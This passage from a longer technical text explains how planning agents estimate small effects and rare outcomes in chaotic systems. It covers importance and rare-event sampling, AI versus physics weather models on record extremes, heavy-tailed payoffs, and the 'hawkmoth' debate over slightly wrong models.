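The number of members limits how well an agent can apply the rule. When the true probability is 5%, the estimate from a 50-member ensemble has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the city's ensemble could show two members with extreme heat or four just by chance. Rarer events are even harder to estimate. If a cyclone has a 2% chance of hitting a town where C/L is 0.01, the town should prepare, but more than a third of 50-member ensembles would contain no hit.

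## Finding how many simulations small effects and rare outcomes need

About a thousand simulated runs were enough to decide whether to buy the logistic-map ticket, which wins a third of the time and is worth about a tenth more than it costs. An agent needs far more runs to detect a small difference between two actions or to estimate the probability of a rare outcome. Choosing the runs more cleverly can sometimes cut the number needed by a factor of a hundred.

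### Comparing two actions under the same luck

To choose between two actions, a planner needs the difference between their average payoffs. Suppose the agent simulates each action N times and pairs up the runs, and each action's payoff has standard deviation σ. The difference within a pair has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the two payoffs. Averaging N pairs divides this by N, so the variance of the estimated difference is

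2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

If the agent makes new random draws for every run, ρ is zero. It can instead simulate both actions in a pair from the same initial state and with the same chance events. Luck that affects both payoffs equally then cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. Statisticians call this common random numbers.

Suppose σ is 1 and the true difference is 0.01. The agent needs 80,000 × (1 − ρ) pairs to get the standard error down to 0.005, which would leave about a 2% chance of ranking the actions wrongly. That is 80,000 if ρ is zero and 800 if ρ is 0.99. An effect a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many pairs in either case. Comparing many plans takes even more, because the plan that ranks first tends to be one whose estimate is too high by chance.

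Common random numbers help only while the paired runs stay similar, and chaos makes them diverge, so the method stops helping past the prediction horizon. Suppose one action adds 10⁻¹⁰ to x at the start of the logistic map and the other does nothing. The payoff is x at some later step, and the agent thinks the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The map's exact formula gives a correlation between the two actions' payoffs of 0.97 at step 30, but by step 45 it is within 0.01 of zero.

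Weather simulations separate in the same way. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest differences between runs grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models lack this rapid growth, so pairs of their runs should stay correlated for longer. That saves computation, but it helps only if the model gets the action's average effect right.

The method keeps working if the action doesn't disturb the chaotic part of the system. A wind farm operator can test two maintenance schedules against the same simulated year of weather, because the choice of schedule has almost no effect on the wind. The correlation between the two schedules' results can stay high all year, although nobody could predict that year's weather.

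After a single nudge to a mixing system, the averages with and without the nudge eventually converge, leaving no difference to measure. The cases that need the most simulations are actions that keep pushing on the chaotic part or change its rules, such as a small change to the logistic map's multiplier. The paired runs lose their correlation, but their averages still differ.

### Exploding derivatives

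A plan may have thousands of adjustable settings, and comparing two values of each would take many runs. If the simulator consists of differentiable formulas, software can calculate from a single run how its payoff would change with each setting. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails in chaotic systems. By the chain rule, the effect of an early change on the final state is the product of the derivatives at every step in between. If those factors are typically larger than 1, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps.

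In the logistic map, x at step 60 is sin²(2⁶⁰θ), where θ is the starting angle. Its derivative with respect to θ is 2⁶⁰ × sin(2⁶¹θ), which is usually around 10¹⁸ in size, positive for some starts and negative for others. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, these derivatives average exactly zero, but an agent estimating that average from random starts would need more than 10³⁵ runs to reduce the standard error to 1. Each derivative is correct for its own path, but it describes extremely narrow bands of starting values that lead to different outcomes, and these don't matter to an agent that can't tell which band it is in.

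Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in Ant, a simulated walking robot. With all random draws fixed, the robot's score varied smoothly with its control settings over a few time steps, but became jagged over more. Averaging over random draws made the curve of the score over eight steps much smoother, but the variance of the derivatives still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

Training the robot with derivatives through 400 steps did not produce a useful way of walking, despite an extensive search for better training settings. Cutting the chain of derivatives at regular intervals worked only for a narrow range of intervals. When the cuts were too close together, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) likewise concludes that training a neural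 network through a chaotic simulation becomes unstable as the simulation gets longer.

An agent can avoid exploding derivatives by estimating the slope from payoffs alone. It raises a setting by s in one run, lowers it by s in another, and divides the difference in payoff by 2s. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each estimate lies between −1/(2s) and 1/(2s), however long the simulation runs. With s at 0.1, 10,000 pairs of runs give a standard error of at most 0.05. This method estimates the average slope over the interval, which may hide finer structure, and the number of runs needed generally rises with the number of settings. But Metz and colleagues recommend such "black box" methods for chaotic systems. They report that PPO, a standard training method that doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily beat all their attempts to train Ant with derivatives.

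### Predicting how an average will shift

Linear response theory predicts how a small, lasting change to a system shifts its long-run averages. If an average varies smoothly with a setting, changing the setting by a small amount ε shifts the average by approximately ε times a fixed slope. *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2019) explains that an agent can calculate this slope entirely from statistics of the unchanged system. Climate scientists have used the theory successfully in models ranging from simplified atmospheres to the coupled atmosphere and ocean.

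If the response is linear, the agent can also estimate a small effect with fewer simulations by making the change ten times as strong and dividing the measured effect by ten. In the earlier example, the difference to detect would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, so 800 pairs would be enough even if the two runs in each pair were uncorrelated. Also simulating a change five times as strong would help check that the effect is proportional to the change.

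A usable slope can exist even when the derivatives along each path grow rapidly. *Linear Response, Or Else* (Baladi, 2014) gives David Ruelle's formula for the slope, which adds up the average effect of a small push one step later, two steps later and so on. The effect grows with time along any one path, but positive and negative effects increasingly cancel when averaged over the long-run distribution, so the terms shrink exponentially and the sum is finite. Ruelle proved this for smooth systems in which the directions that stretch and those that shrink stay clearly separate everywhere.

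Wormell and Gottwald recount that early successes led scientists to believe that chaotic systems in general have a linear response, until Baladi and co-workers proved that the logistic map doesn't. The multipliers that make the map chaotic are mixed in with others that produce repeating cycles. At 3.83, for example, x settles into a cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Baladi notes that multipliers meeting a standard condition for chaos take up a positive share of the range but never fill an interval, however short. An agent can therefore change the map's behavior from chaos to a cycle by changing the multiplier very slightly.

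The theory can also fail less severely. For some simpler maps, made of two steep pieces joined at a corner, Baladi reports that changing the rule by t can shift an average by at least a constant times t × ln(1/t). Divided by t, this minimum shift is three times as large when t is one in a million as when t is one in a hundred. An agent that estimated the effect of a small change by scaling down the effect of a large one could therefore underestimate it.

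Large systems often have a linear response even when their parts don't. Wormell and Gottwald studied averages over big collections of logistic maps. The average had a linear response for practical purposes when the maps' multipliers were spread smoothly between 3.7 and 3.8, but not when the multipliers took only three values and the maps didn't affect each other. Interaction between the maps restored the linear response in finite collections, because their combined fluctuations acted like random noise. However, parts that each have a linear response can also form an infinitely large collection that is chaotic as a whole and lacks one.

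Wormell and Gottwald share the majority view that typical large systems have a linear response, but say the exact conditions for it remain an open question. A planner should therefore test for a linear response in the system and the average that the decision depends on.

### Why rare outcomes need so many runs

For an outcome with probability p, the standard error after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). If the agent wants this to be a fraction ε of p itself, it needs

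N = (1 − p)/(pε²)

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million simulations. The outcome would happen in about a hundred of them, and the rest would provide very little information.

Importance sampling makes the rare outcome more common in the simulation, then corrects for the change. Suppose a river floods a town only after an exceptionally wet spring. Such a spring comes one year in 100, and one in 100 of them leads to a flood, so the chance of a flood in any year is 1 in 10,000. An agent that simulates only wet springs needs 9,900 runs to estimate the chance that one leads to a flood to within 10%. It then multiplies that estimate by 1/100 to get the chance of a flood in any year. In general, the agent weights each run by its true probability divided by its probability of being simulated.

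Saving computation this way depends on knowing what leads to the outcome. If floods can also follow dry springs, this agent will never simulate those floods and will underestimate the danger. If it simulates only a few dry springs, each flood in those runs will carry a very large weight, and the estimate will be erratic. Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, explain that with well-chosen runs the computation saved grows in proportion to 1/p, so the method can help most with the rarest events.

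In a chaotic system, the agent usually can't tell which of today's possible states will lead to a heatwave in a month. Rare-event algorithms make the selection as the simulations proceed:

1. The agent starts several hundred runs from different states.
2. It pauses them at regular intervals and scores each one by how likely it seems to end in the rare outcome.
3. It copies the runs with high scores and stops those with low scores. It also disturbs each copy slightly, and chaos then makes the copies diverge.
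4. At the end it counts the rare outcomes, weighting each run to undo the selection. If it copied one run into three, for example, each copy gets a third of the original's weight.

Ragone and colleagues applied this to 90-day heatwaves in PlaSim, a simplified climate model. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained only one 90-day period in which western Europe was more than 2 °C warmer than normal. The algorithm produced several hundred with a fraction of the computation an ordinary simulation would need. With about 1,000 simulated years in total, they estimated the frequency of heatwaves that occur once in a million to ten million years.

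Their scores depended on how each run had developed since the last pause. This works for season-long heat, because a warm month makes a warm season more likely, but it fails for week-long heatwaves, which today's temperature does little to predict. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) found that scoring runs by current temperature gave a false upper limit on heatwaves, at about the once-a-century level.

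They instead trained an AI model on 100 simulated years from PlaSim and used its forecasts to score the runs. Their estimates for France and the US Midwest, each from 400 runs, agreed with a reference set of 50,000 ordinary runs, even for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heatwaves expected at least once in about 50 years. For a heatwave expected once in 10,000 years, the new method was more than 100 times as efficient on most measures. The exception was the variance of the French estimates, where the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events.

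In 50,000 runs of the AI model by itself, the results were inaccurate even for heatwaves expected once a decade. The model could still guide the search because it only helped to select which runs to copy, while PlaSim produced the heatwaves and the weights corrected for the copying. A poor forecast from the AI model therefore wastes computation but doesn't bias the estimate. Errors in PlaSim do bias it, and Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well PlaSim's rare events match those of the real climate.

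An agent can also search directly for a way that an extreme event could happen. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, calculated derivatives through a weather model to find small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. An emergency planner could use such a storm in an exercise, but couldn't calculate an expected loss from it alone, because the search doesn't give the storm's probability.

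### Extremes unlike anything in the training data

No sampling method can find an event that the world model never produces. Physics-based models use equations that apply beyond past records, whereas AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on. They removed every training sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly category 3 or above, then tested the model on 20 storms of category 5, the strongest. Central pressure in such storms falls below 970 hectopascals, but the model's typical forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from an already strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The cause was the missing storms rather than the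 smaller amount of data, because another version did about as well as the full model after losing the same number of randomly chosen samples without strong storms.

FourCastNet did better when the training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. It predicted some intense storms in that basin, apparently by applying what it had learned from the others.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) provided further evidence against AI models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, on heat, cold and wind that broke local monthly records in 2018 and 2020. The European Centre's physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every forecast length, although most of the AI models did better on ordinary weather. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which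 the record was broken, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the models can't extrapolate properly.

Later work disputed that conclusion because each of these AI models makes a single forecast that resembles an average of possible futures. Suppose temperatures from 33 to 41 °C are possible and their average is 36. Anyone who checks only the days that reached 40 will find the forecast at least 4 degrees too low every time, even though 36 was the right average. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that the error of even a perfect average forecast can grow as investigators select more extreme days.

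Zhang, Fischer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also selected cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But the ranking changes with other methods. When *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model, GraphCast and FuXi usually gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, even at record-breaking levels. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models contain similar amounts of information, and that rankings differ mainly because each score penalises different kinds of miscalibration.

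A planner needs to test a model's ensembles to know whether it gives unprecedented weather a reasonable probability. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2, the range was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble to a similar level, but made it predict records too often.

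Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather that went well beyond local records. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat, and 55% to 62% better on heat that beat the record by at least twice the standard deviation of the local monthly maximum.

The larger figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because only 28 cases were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, so the AI ensembles gained much of their advantage by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 scored about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The results for wind were mixed. For record heat, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their lead when Van Velthoven and colleagues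 checked the forecasts against a different set of weather data.

These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure, because a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. Record heat in one country may be ordinary in a hotter one. Sun and colleagues, however, removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from FourCastNet's training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

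AI ensembles can therefore forecast heat beyond local records, but there is much less reason to trust them with events stronger than anything similar in their training data. The clearest evidence against them comes from one model that made single forecasts, and newer ensembles might do better on the same test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) calls this an open question. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) found that only a handful of the 73 studies it reviewed looked explicitly at record-breaking events. For now, an agent planning for an unprecedented storm should also run a physics-based model.

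### When the average never settles

More runs bring an estimate closer to the true average only if a finite average exists. Three more tickets on the logistic map have payoffs that become very large when x is close to zero at step 60. Their median payoffs are 1.19, 1.41 and 2.

| Payoff | Expected value | Average payoff as the agent adds runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by the fourth root of x | 1.67 | Settles slowly. The variance is infinite, so the usual standard error formula fails |
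| 1/√x | Infinite | Typically rises by about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in runs |
| 1/x | Infinite | Typically rises about tenfold with every tenfold increase in runs |

These payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The second ticket pays more than a large amount M with a probability of about 0.64/M. A payoff ten times as large is only ten times as rare, so payoffs between a million and ten million add as much to the expected value as those between 10 and 100, and the sum grows without limit as larger payoffs are included.

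A real seller can't pay an unlimited amount, so the second ticket's expected value is finite but depends on the seller's limit. It is 9.9 if the seller can pay up to a million and 18.7 if the limit is a trillion. In more than 99% of simulations with 10,000 runs, no payoff would exceed a million, so the two versions would look identical. To tell them apart, the agent has to know the seller's limit and calculate or sample the extreme payoffs separately.

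De Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that, for a very general kind of agent, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could simulate. These probabilities may shrink quickly, for example by half with each program on a list, but no faster than some rate that a program could calculate. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives and has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions guaranteed to give more than any chosen amount of utility. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

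The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list prints before it stops. No program can calculate a function that stays above B forever. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that gives the agent at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink at a rate that a program could calculate, so infinitely many of the environments have enough utility to each add at least 1 to the expected utility. More experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of these environments fit any finite set of observations.

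De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees a finite expected utility. But an agent near the upper bound hardly cares about further improvements, however large they seem by other standards. If the bound is very high, unlikely outcomes can still dominate the decision, as they do with the capped ticket.

The agent could instead consider fewer environments, but it would then have to treat some possibilities as certainly false without evidence against them. It could also value the state of the world rather than its own perceptions. De Blanc calls the focus on perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about how one perceives one's family rather than about the family itself. The theorem doesn't apply without this assumption, but a similar argument might still work for some utility functions over states of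 the world. Some unbounded utility functions that no program can calculate have finite expected values, but an agent could hardly plan with them.

Some decision theorists would ignore outcomes below a certain probability. The result then depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities, because splitting one outcome into a thousand slightly different versions could put every version below the threshold.

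The theorem does not apply to an ordinary planning program because such a program simulates a limited number of steps and can represent only a limited range of payoffs. Its expected values always exist, but if the payoffs are heavy-tailed, those expected values may depend mostly on where the designer set the limits.

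## Allowing for a model that is slightly wrong

So far, the buyer of the logistic-map ticket has known the map's exact rule. Real forecasters usually have equations that are only roughly right. If no choice of parameters would make the equations correct, the model has a structural error.

Frigg and colleagues argue that even a very small error in the structure of a model's equations can ruin its probability forecasts. An agent can use probabilities to handle uncertainty about the initial state, but in their view it has no comparable way to handle uncertainty about the equations.

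### The demon's two apprentices

In their thought experiment, Laplace's demon has two apprentices who can calculate as fast as the demon. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but can't measure the initial state exactly. The Freshman Apprentice can't measure it exactly either, and his equation is slightly wrong.

They forecast the number of fish in a pond, where x is the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map, 4x(1 − x). The true rule is

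0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.32 × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

The two rules give almost the same answers, though they look quite different. If the Freshman's rule gives y, the true rule gives y − 0.02y(1 − y). The gap is largest when y is 0.5, where it is 0.005. From a population of 0.853, for example, the Freshman predicts 0.500 for the next week, and the true figure is 0.495.

Each apprentice starts with the same ensemble of 1,024 states close to the true one, runs it forward, and counts how many members fall in each of 32 equal bins. The two forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four steps, but barely at all after eight. The Senior's forecast still gives a reasonable probability to what actually happens, but the Freshman's gives high probabilities to populations that don't occur and almost none to the one that does.

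Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. At step eight, the Freshman's forecast agreed with the Senior's in about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the relative entropy, a measure of how much the two forecasts differ, was 7 or more. A relative entropy of 7 means that the Freshman typically gives the outcomes he expects about 1,100 times the probability that the Senior gives them.

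The horizon formula explains the timing, because an error of 0.005 that doubles at every step fills the whole range after 7.6 steps. The Freshman's ensemble allows for his uncertainty about the start but not for the larger error that his equation adds, so it stays narrow while it drifts away from the true state. From a start of exactly 0.3, his rule gives 0.448 at step eight and the true rule gives 0.345, three bins lower.

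Better measurements would mislead the Freshman for longer. If he knew the starting state to ten decimal places, his ensemble would stay narrow until around step 33, so from about step eight to step 33 he would be confident and usually wrong.

### The Pond Casino

At step four, the Freshman's forecast still looks close to the Senior's, so the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the population will be in four steps later. He sets the payout for each bin at 1 divided by his probability for it. If his probabilities were right, every bet would be fair.

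Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know nothing that the casino doesn't. One always bets a tenth of his money on bins with a stated probability above 1/2, another on bins between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the least likely bins. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money and two are broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and tried 2,048 starting ensembles, most of the casinos failed within a few rounds and none lasted beyond about 40.

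The casino loses most on outcomes that it wrongly considers very unlikely. If it gives a bin a probability of 1 in 1,000, it pays £1,000 for a winning £1 bet. If the true probability is 1 in 100, it loses an average of £9 per bet, although its forecast is off by less than one percentage point. A planner who faces large losses from rare events is in the same position, but one choosing between two roads to the airport can usually ignore an error that small.

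### How typical is the Freshman's failure?

Critics of climate forecasts have a strong argument if this failure is common. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith call sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues argue that we should presume nonlinear models have this sensitivity until somebody shows otherwise.

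Frigg and colleagues base the presumption on the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar rule produces the same overall pattern of paths, apart from slight stretching. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems can't be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues take this as a sign that the Freshman's trouble is widespread, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved that a lack of structural stability makes probability forecasts diverge.

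Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that a forecaster can't infer from a lack of structural stability how large the errors will be, how soon they will appear or how many similar models have them. A system lacks structural stability if, however narrowly we define "similar", even one similar rule behaves differently, and the difference may be slight. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately. The usual definition doesn't even cover the logistic map, because it requires a reversible rule, and the map takes both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84.

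They also prove two theorems to show that a small one-step error is a poor measure of similarity:

- A modeller can add a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a rule and keep the largest one-step error below any chosen limit. Some of the resulting rules soon diverge from the original, and others stay close to it forever.
- Infinitely many polynomials have large coefficients but stay close to zero everywhere between 0 and 1, because their terms nearly cancel. Nabergall and colleagues argue that the change to the Freshman's equation is of this kind, so it is a large change that only looks small.

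The theorems are correct, but they barely weaken this example. The fish population always stays between 0 and 1, so the extra terms' behavior outside that range doesn't matter. The two rules are also close by a stricter standard than one-step error, since their slopes never differ by more than 2%. The horizon formula suggests that most errors of about 0.005 would spoil a narrow forecast at around the same step, whatever their exact form.

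Nabergall and colleagues argue more convincingly that modellers have to look at the evidence for each model. They report that weather and climate modellers find that small structural changes usually make little difference, with some important exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European Centre's ensemble accurately predicted landfall near New York, while the main US ensemble predicted that the storm would move out to sea.

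Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well it can supply probabilities for decisions. This conditional claim is narrower than the 2014 claim that the slightest structural error compromises the probability forecasts of a nonlinear model. It also leaves forecasters to find out how badly a given model is affected.

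In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) observes that both sides accept that structural error is a real problem in some cases and disagree mainly about how many. Lam defends the relevance of structural stability because a model that has a different pattern of long-run behaviour from the real system can mislead a planner, even if nobody can say how fast its errors grow. But Smale's theorem does not settle whether particular classes of climate model are stable.

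Weather forecasts are the best evidence against a general presumption that slightly wrong models give unreliable probabilities. Every weather model has structural errors, yet forecasters have checked their probabilities against thousands of outcomes and found some ensembles well calibrated. The presumption is more reasonable where nobody can make that check, as with Frigg and colleagues' main real example, the British project UKCP09. It offered probabilities for details such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080.

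*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) proposes a test that is more useful than any analogy with chaos: whether a conclusion would survive other assumptions that the evidence also allows. If a thermometer could be a few degrees out, a reading of −5 °C supports the claim that it is freezing outside better than a reading of −1 °C does. Conclusions can fail this test even in very simple systems. For a planet with a nearly circular orbit, seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly tell whether the sun was at a focus of the ellipse or at its centre, yet gravity must weaken with the square of distance in the first case and grow in proportion to distance in the second.

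### A nearly right average from a wrong equation

The Freshman's valuation of the ticket passes Dethier's test, although his forecast for step eight fails it. Suppose the ticket now wins if the pond's x is above 0.75 at step 60. He still puts the chance of a win at one third.

We can work out the true share from the angles used earlier, where x = sin²θ and each step of the logistic map doubles θ. The true rule also lowers the angle by up to 0.29 degrees at each step. In the long run, this makes angles near zero about 1% more common than in an even spread and angles near 90 degrees about 1% less common. The share of time x spends above 0.75 falls from 0.333 to 0.331. The Freshman expects to gain 0.033 on each ticket and gains about 0.031, so he is right to buy it.

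Frigg and colleagues found the same recovery in their simulations, where the two apprentices' distributions look alike again by steps 16 and 32. They warn that this won't happen with every model, and that the real climate has no fixed long-run distribution to return to because conditions keep changing.

The average stays close to correct here partly because both rules turn 0.5 into exactly 1 and 1 into 0, which keeps x moving over the whole range. Another error of the same size can change the long-run behaviour completely. Suppose the true rule is 3.83x(1 − x) and the agent's model uses 3.81 instead, so the largest one-step error is again 0.005. Under the true rule, x settles into the repeating cycle described earlier, which has no values between 0.6 and 0.9, so a ticket that pays in that range never wins. In the agent's model, x keeps returning to that range and the ticket wins often.

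Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, prove when a nearly correct model gives nearly correct probabilities at every future time. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The true system is structurally stable, so similar rules have similar long-run distributions.
- It mixes, or has a long-run distribution that other distributions approach.
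- The model is close to the true rule in its slopes as well as its values.

The initial uncertainty must also be spread smoothly enough. Without a long-run distribution of this kind, the provable bound on the forecast's error grows exponentially, as it does for a forecast of the exact state.

This is consistent with the Freshman's failure at step eight, because a narrower initial spread requires a more accurate model. If he knew the starting value only to within 0.05, that uncertainty would cover the whole range after about four steps, before a model error of 0.005 had time to matter much. If he knew it to ten decimal places, his equation would have to be about as accurate as his measurement to keep his probabilities right throughout.

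### Models learned from data

A neural network trained to predict the next state of a chaotic system is in the Freshman's position, because its one-step error is small but never zero. Louw and Ortega describe an earlier experiment in which two networks made good short-term forecasts of a chaotic system. Both forecasts eventually diverged from the exact state. One network's output became unlike anything in its training data, while the other's still looked as though it came from the true system.

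In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural networks on 10,000 points from one simulated path of Lorenz '63, a chaotic system with three variables that represents rising warm air in a very simplified way. One network predicted the system's rate of change with an average error of less than 5% over 8,000 test points, but over a long run it produced a path unlike almost any path of the true system.

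They then trained networks of the same designs to match slopes as well as values. The slopes describe how a small change in the current state changes the next one. The table shows the distance between the true and learned long-run distributions, which is how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. For scale, the system's variables range over roughly 40 units or more.

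| Type of network | Trained on values only | Trained on values and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Residual network | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 |

The slopes matter because a chaotic system stretches differences in some directions and shrinks them in others. The networks trained on values alone got the stretching rate about right, at 0.9, but not the shrinking rate, which is about −14.5 in the true system. Shrinking pulls stray states back to the region where the system normally moves, so a network that gets it wrong can predict states the true system never visits. Even the residual network, whose long-run averages were fairly accurate, had badly wrong rates.

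Park and colleagues use shadowing to explain why slope training works. In an ideal class of chaotic systems, if a model is close enough to the true system in both values and slopes, then for each true path the model has a path that starts at a slightly different point and stays nearby forever. But this doesn't guarantee the right averages, because the true path that a model follows might be unusual, like the logistic sequence that starts at 0.75 and stays there.

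An agent can calculate slopes if it is learning to imitate a simulator, but it has to estimate them if it has only measurements, and noise makes this harder. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) reports that as noise in the data rose, models trained in the ordinary way produced increasingly wrong long-run distributions. Training with information about how neighbouring states move reduced this problem, as did DySLIM, a method that directly rewards matching the true long-run distribution. DySLIM was slightly more accurate in the long run, and the two methods did about equally well in the short term.

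*Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) also trains models on the long-run distribution, by dividing the possible states into cells and matching how often the system visits each one. The argument is that even a good model soon departs from the recorded path, so penalising it for every departure is too strict.

Such penalties can do harm. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) proves that training a deterministic model to minimise squared error over long chaotic paths suppresses its variability. Past the prediction horizon, such training rewards the model for always predicting average conditions. An agent that used such a model would undervalue a bet on extreme states.

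Many general-purpose forecasting models have a similar fault. *Position* (2026) tested models for time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly temperatures) on chaotic systems. In the long run, the predictions of typical models either diverged to impossible values or became constant. Among large pretrained models used without further training, only DynaMix reproduced the chaotic behaviour, while the others settled into a constant value or a repeating cycle. A planner can detect this fault by running the model far beyond its prediction horizon and comparing the range and frequency of its states with those in a long record. This check doesn't test whether the model predicts the effects of the planner's own actions.

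### Using several models

An agent that doubts its model can also run other models. The two forecasts for Sandy differed from each other more than the members within either ensemble did, so a forecaster with only one ensemble would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

Frigg and colleagues object to turning a set of models into a single probability. Nobody can list all possible models or say how much weight each deserves, and the true one may not be in the set. But a planner doesn't always need exact weights. Suppose one model gives a city an 80% chance of a direct hit and another gives it none, and preparing costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. The city should prepare if it gives the first model a weight of more than about 6%. Few people would give that model less weight without good evidence against it.

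Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because models often share equations, data and simplifications. Ten models that omit the same process can agree closely and all be wrong. Nabergall and colleagues mention the ozone hole, which depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Any number of models without those reactions would have missed it.

### Adding randomness for what the model omits

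The Freshman could widen his ensemble to allow for the error in his equation. If he compared his one-step predictions with actual fish counts, he would find errors of up to 0.005. He could then add a random error of about that size to every member at every step. By step eight, his ensemble would spread over much of the range. It would be less informative than the Senior's, but it would seldom rule out what happened.

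This weakens the claim that nothing comparable to an ensemble helps against structural error. Adding noise works imperfectly, because structural errors aren't really random. The true rule always gives a slightly lower population than the Freshman's, so noise centred on zero would leave his forecasts a little too high.

The size and pattern of the noise also matter over longer periods. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* reports that noise gave both skilful ensembles and realistic long-run statistics when researchers tuned it on whole forecast paths, using a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Models tuned one step at a time often fail to capture long-run behaviour because the effects of missing processes can build up. Lam reports that some climate scientists also use random terms because the terms may make a model's results less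 sensitive to small changes in its equations.

### Correcting past errors

If an agent's errors follow a pattern, it can do better by correcting them than by adding noise. The Freshman's errors all lie on the curve 0.02y(1 − y), so with accurate counts he could fit the curve and subtract it from his predictions, which would give him the Senior's equation. If each count was typically off by 0.01, he would need about 100 observations near a given population to measure the error there to within 0.001.

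A correction is reliable only in conditions like those in which the agent measured the errors. The agent could learn little about crowding near a pond's limit from records of a pond that was never more than half full. Similarly, nobody could have learned about the ozone hole by correcting forecasts from before industry released the chemicals that cause it.

Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth, quoted by Dethier, compare forecasting the climate with structurally wrong models to forecasting Mercury's orbit with Newton's laws. They argue that the errors eventually become misleading, and that a simple correction derived only from other Newtonian models can't remove them. Dethier replies that the Newtonian error for Mercury after a century is about a fortieth of the moon's apparent width, and hardly any decision depends on a difference that small. Comparing models won't reveal an error they all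 share, but that error may be too small to affect the choice.

### Giving a range instead of one probability

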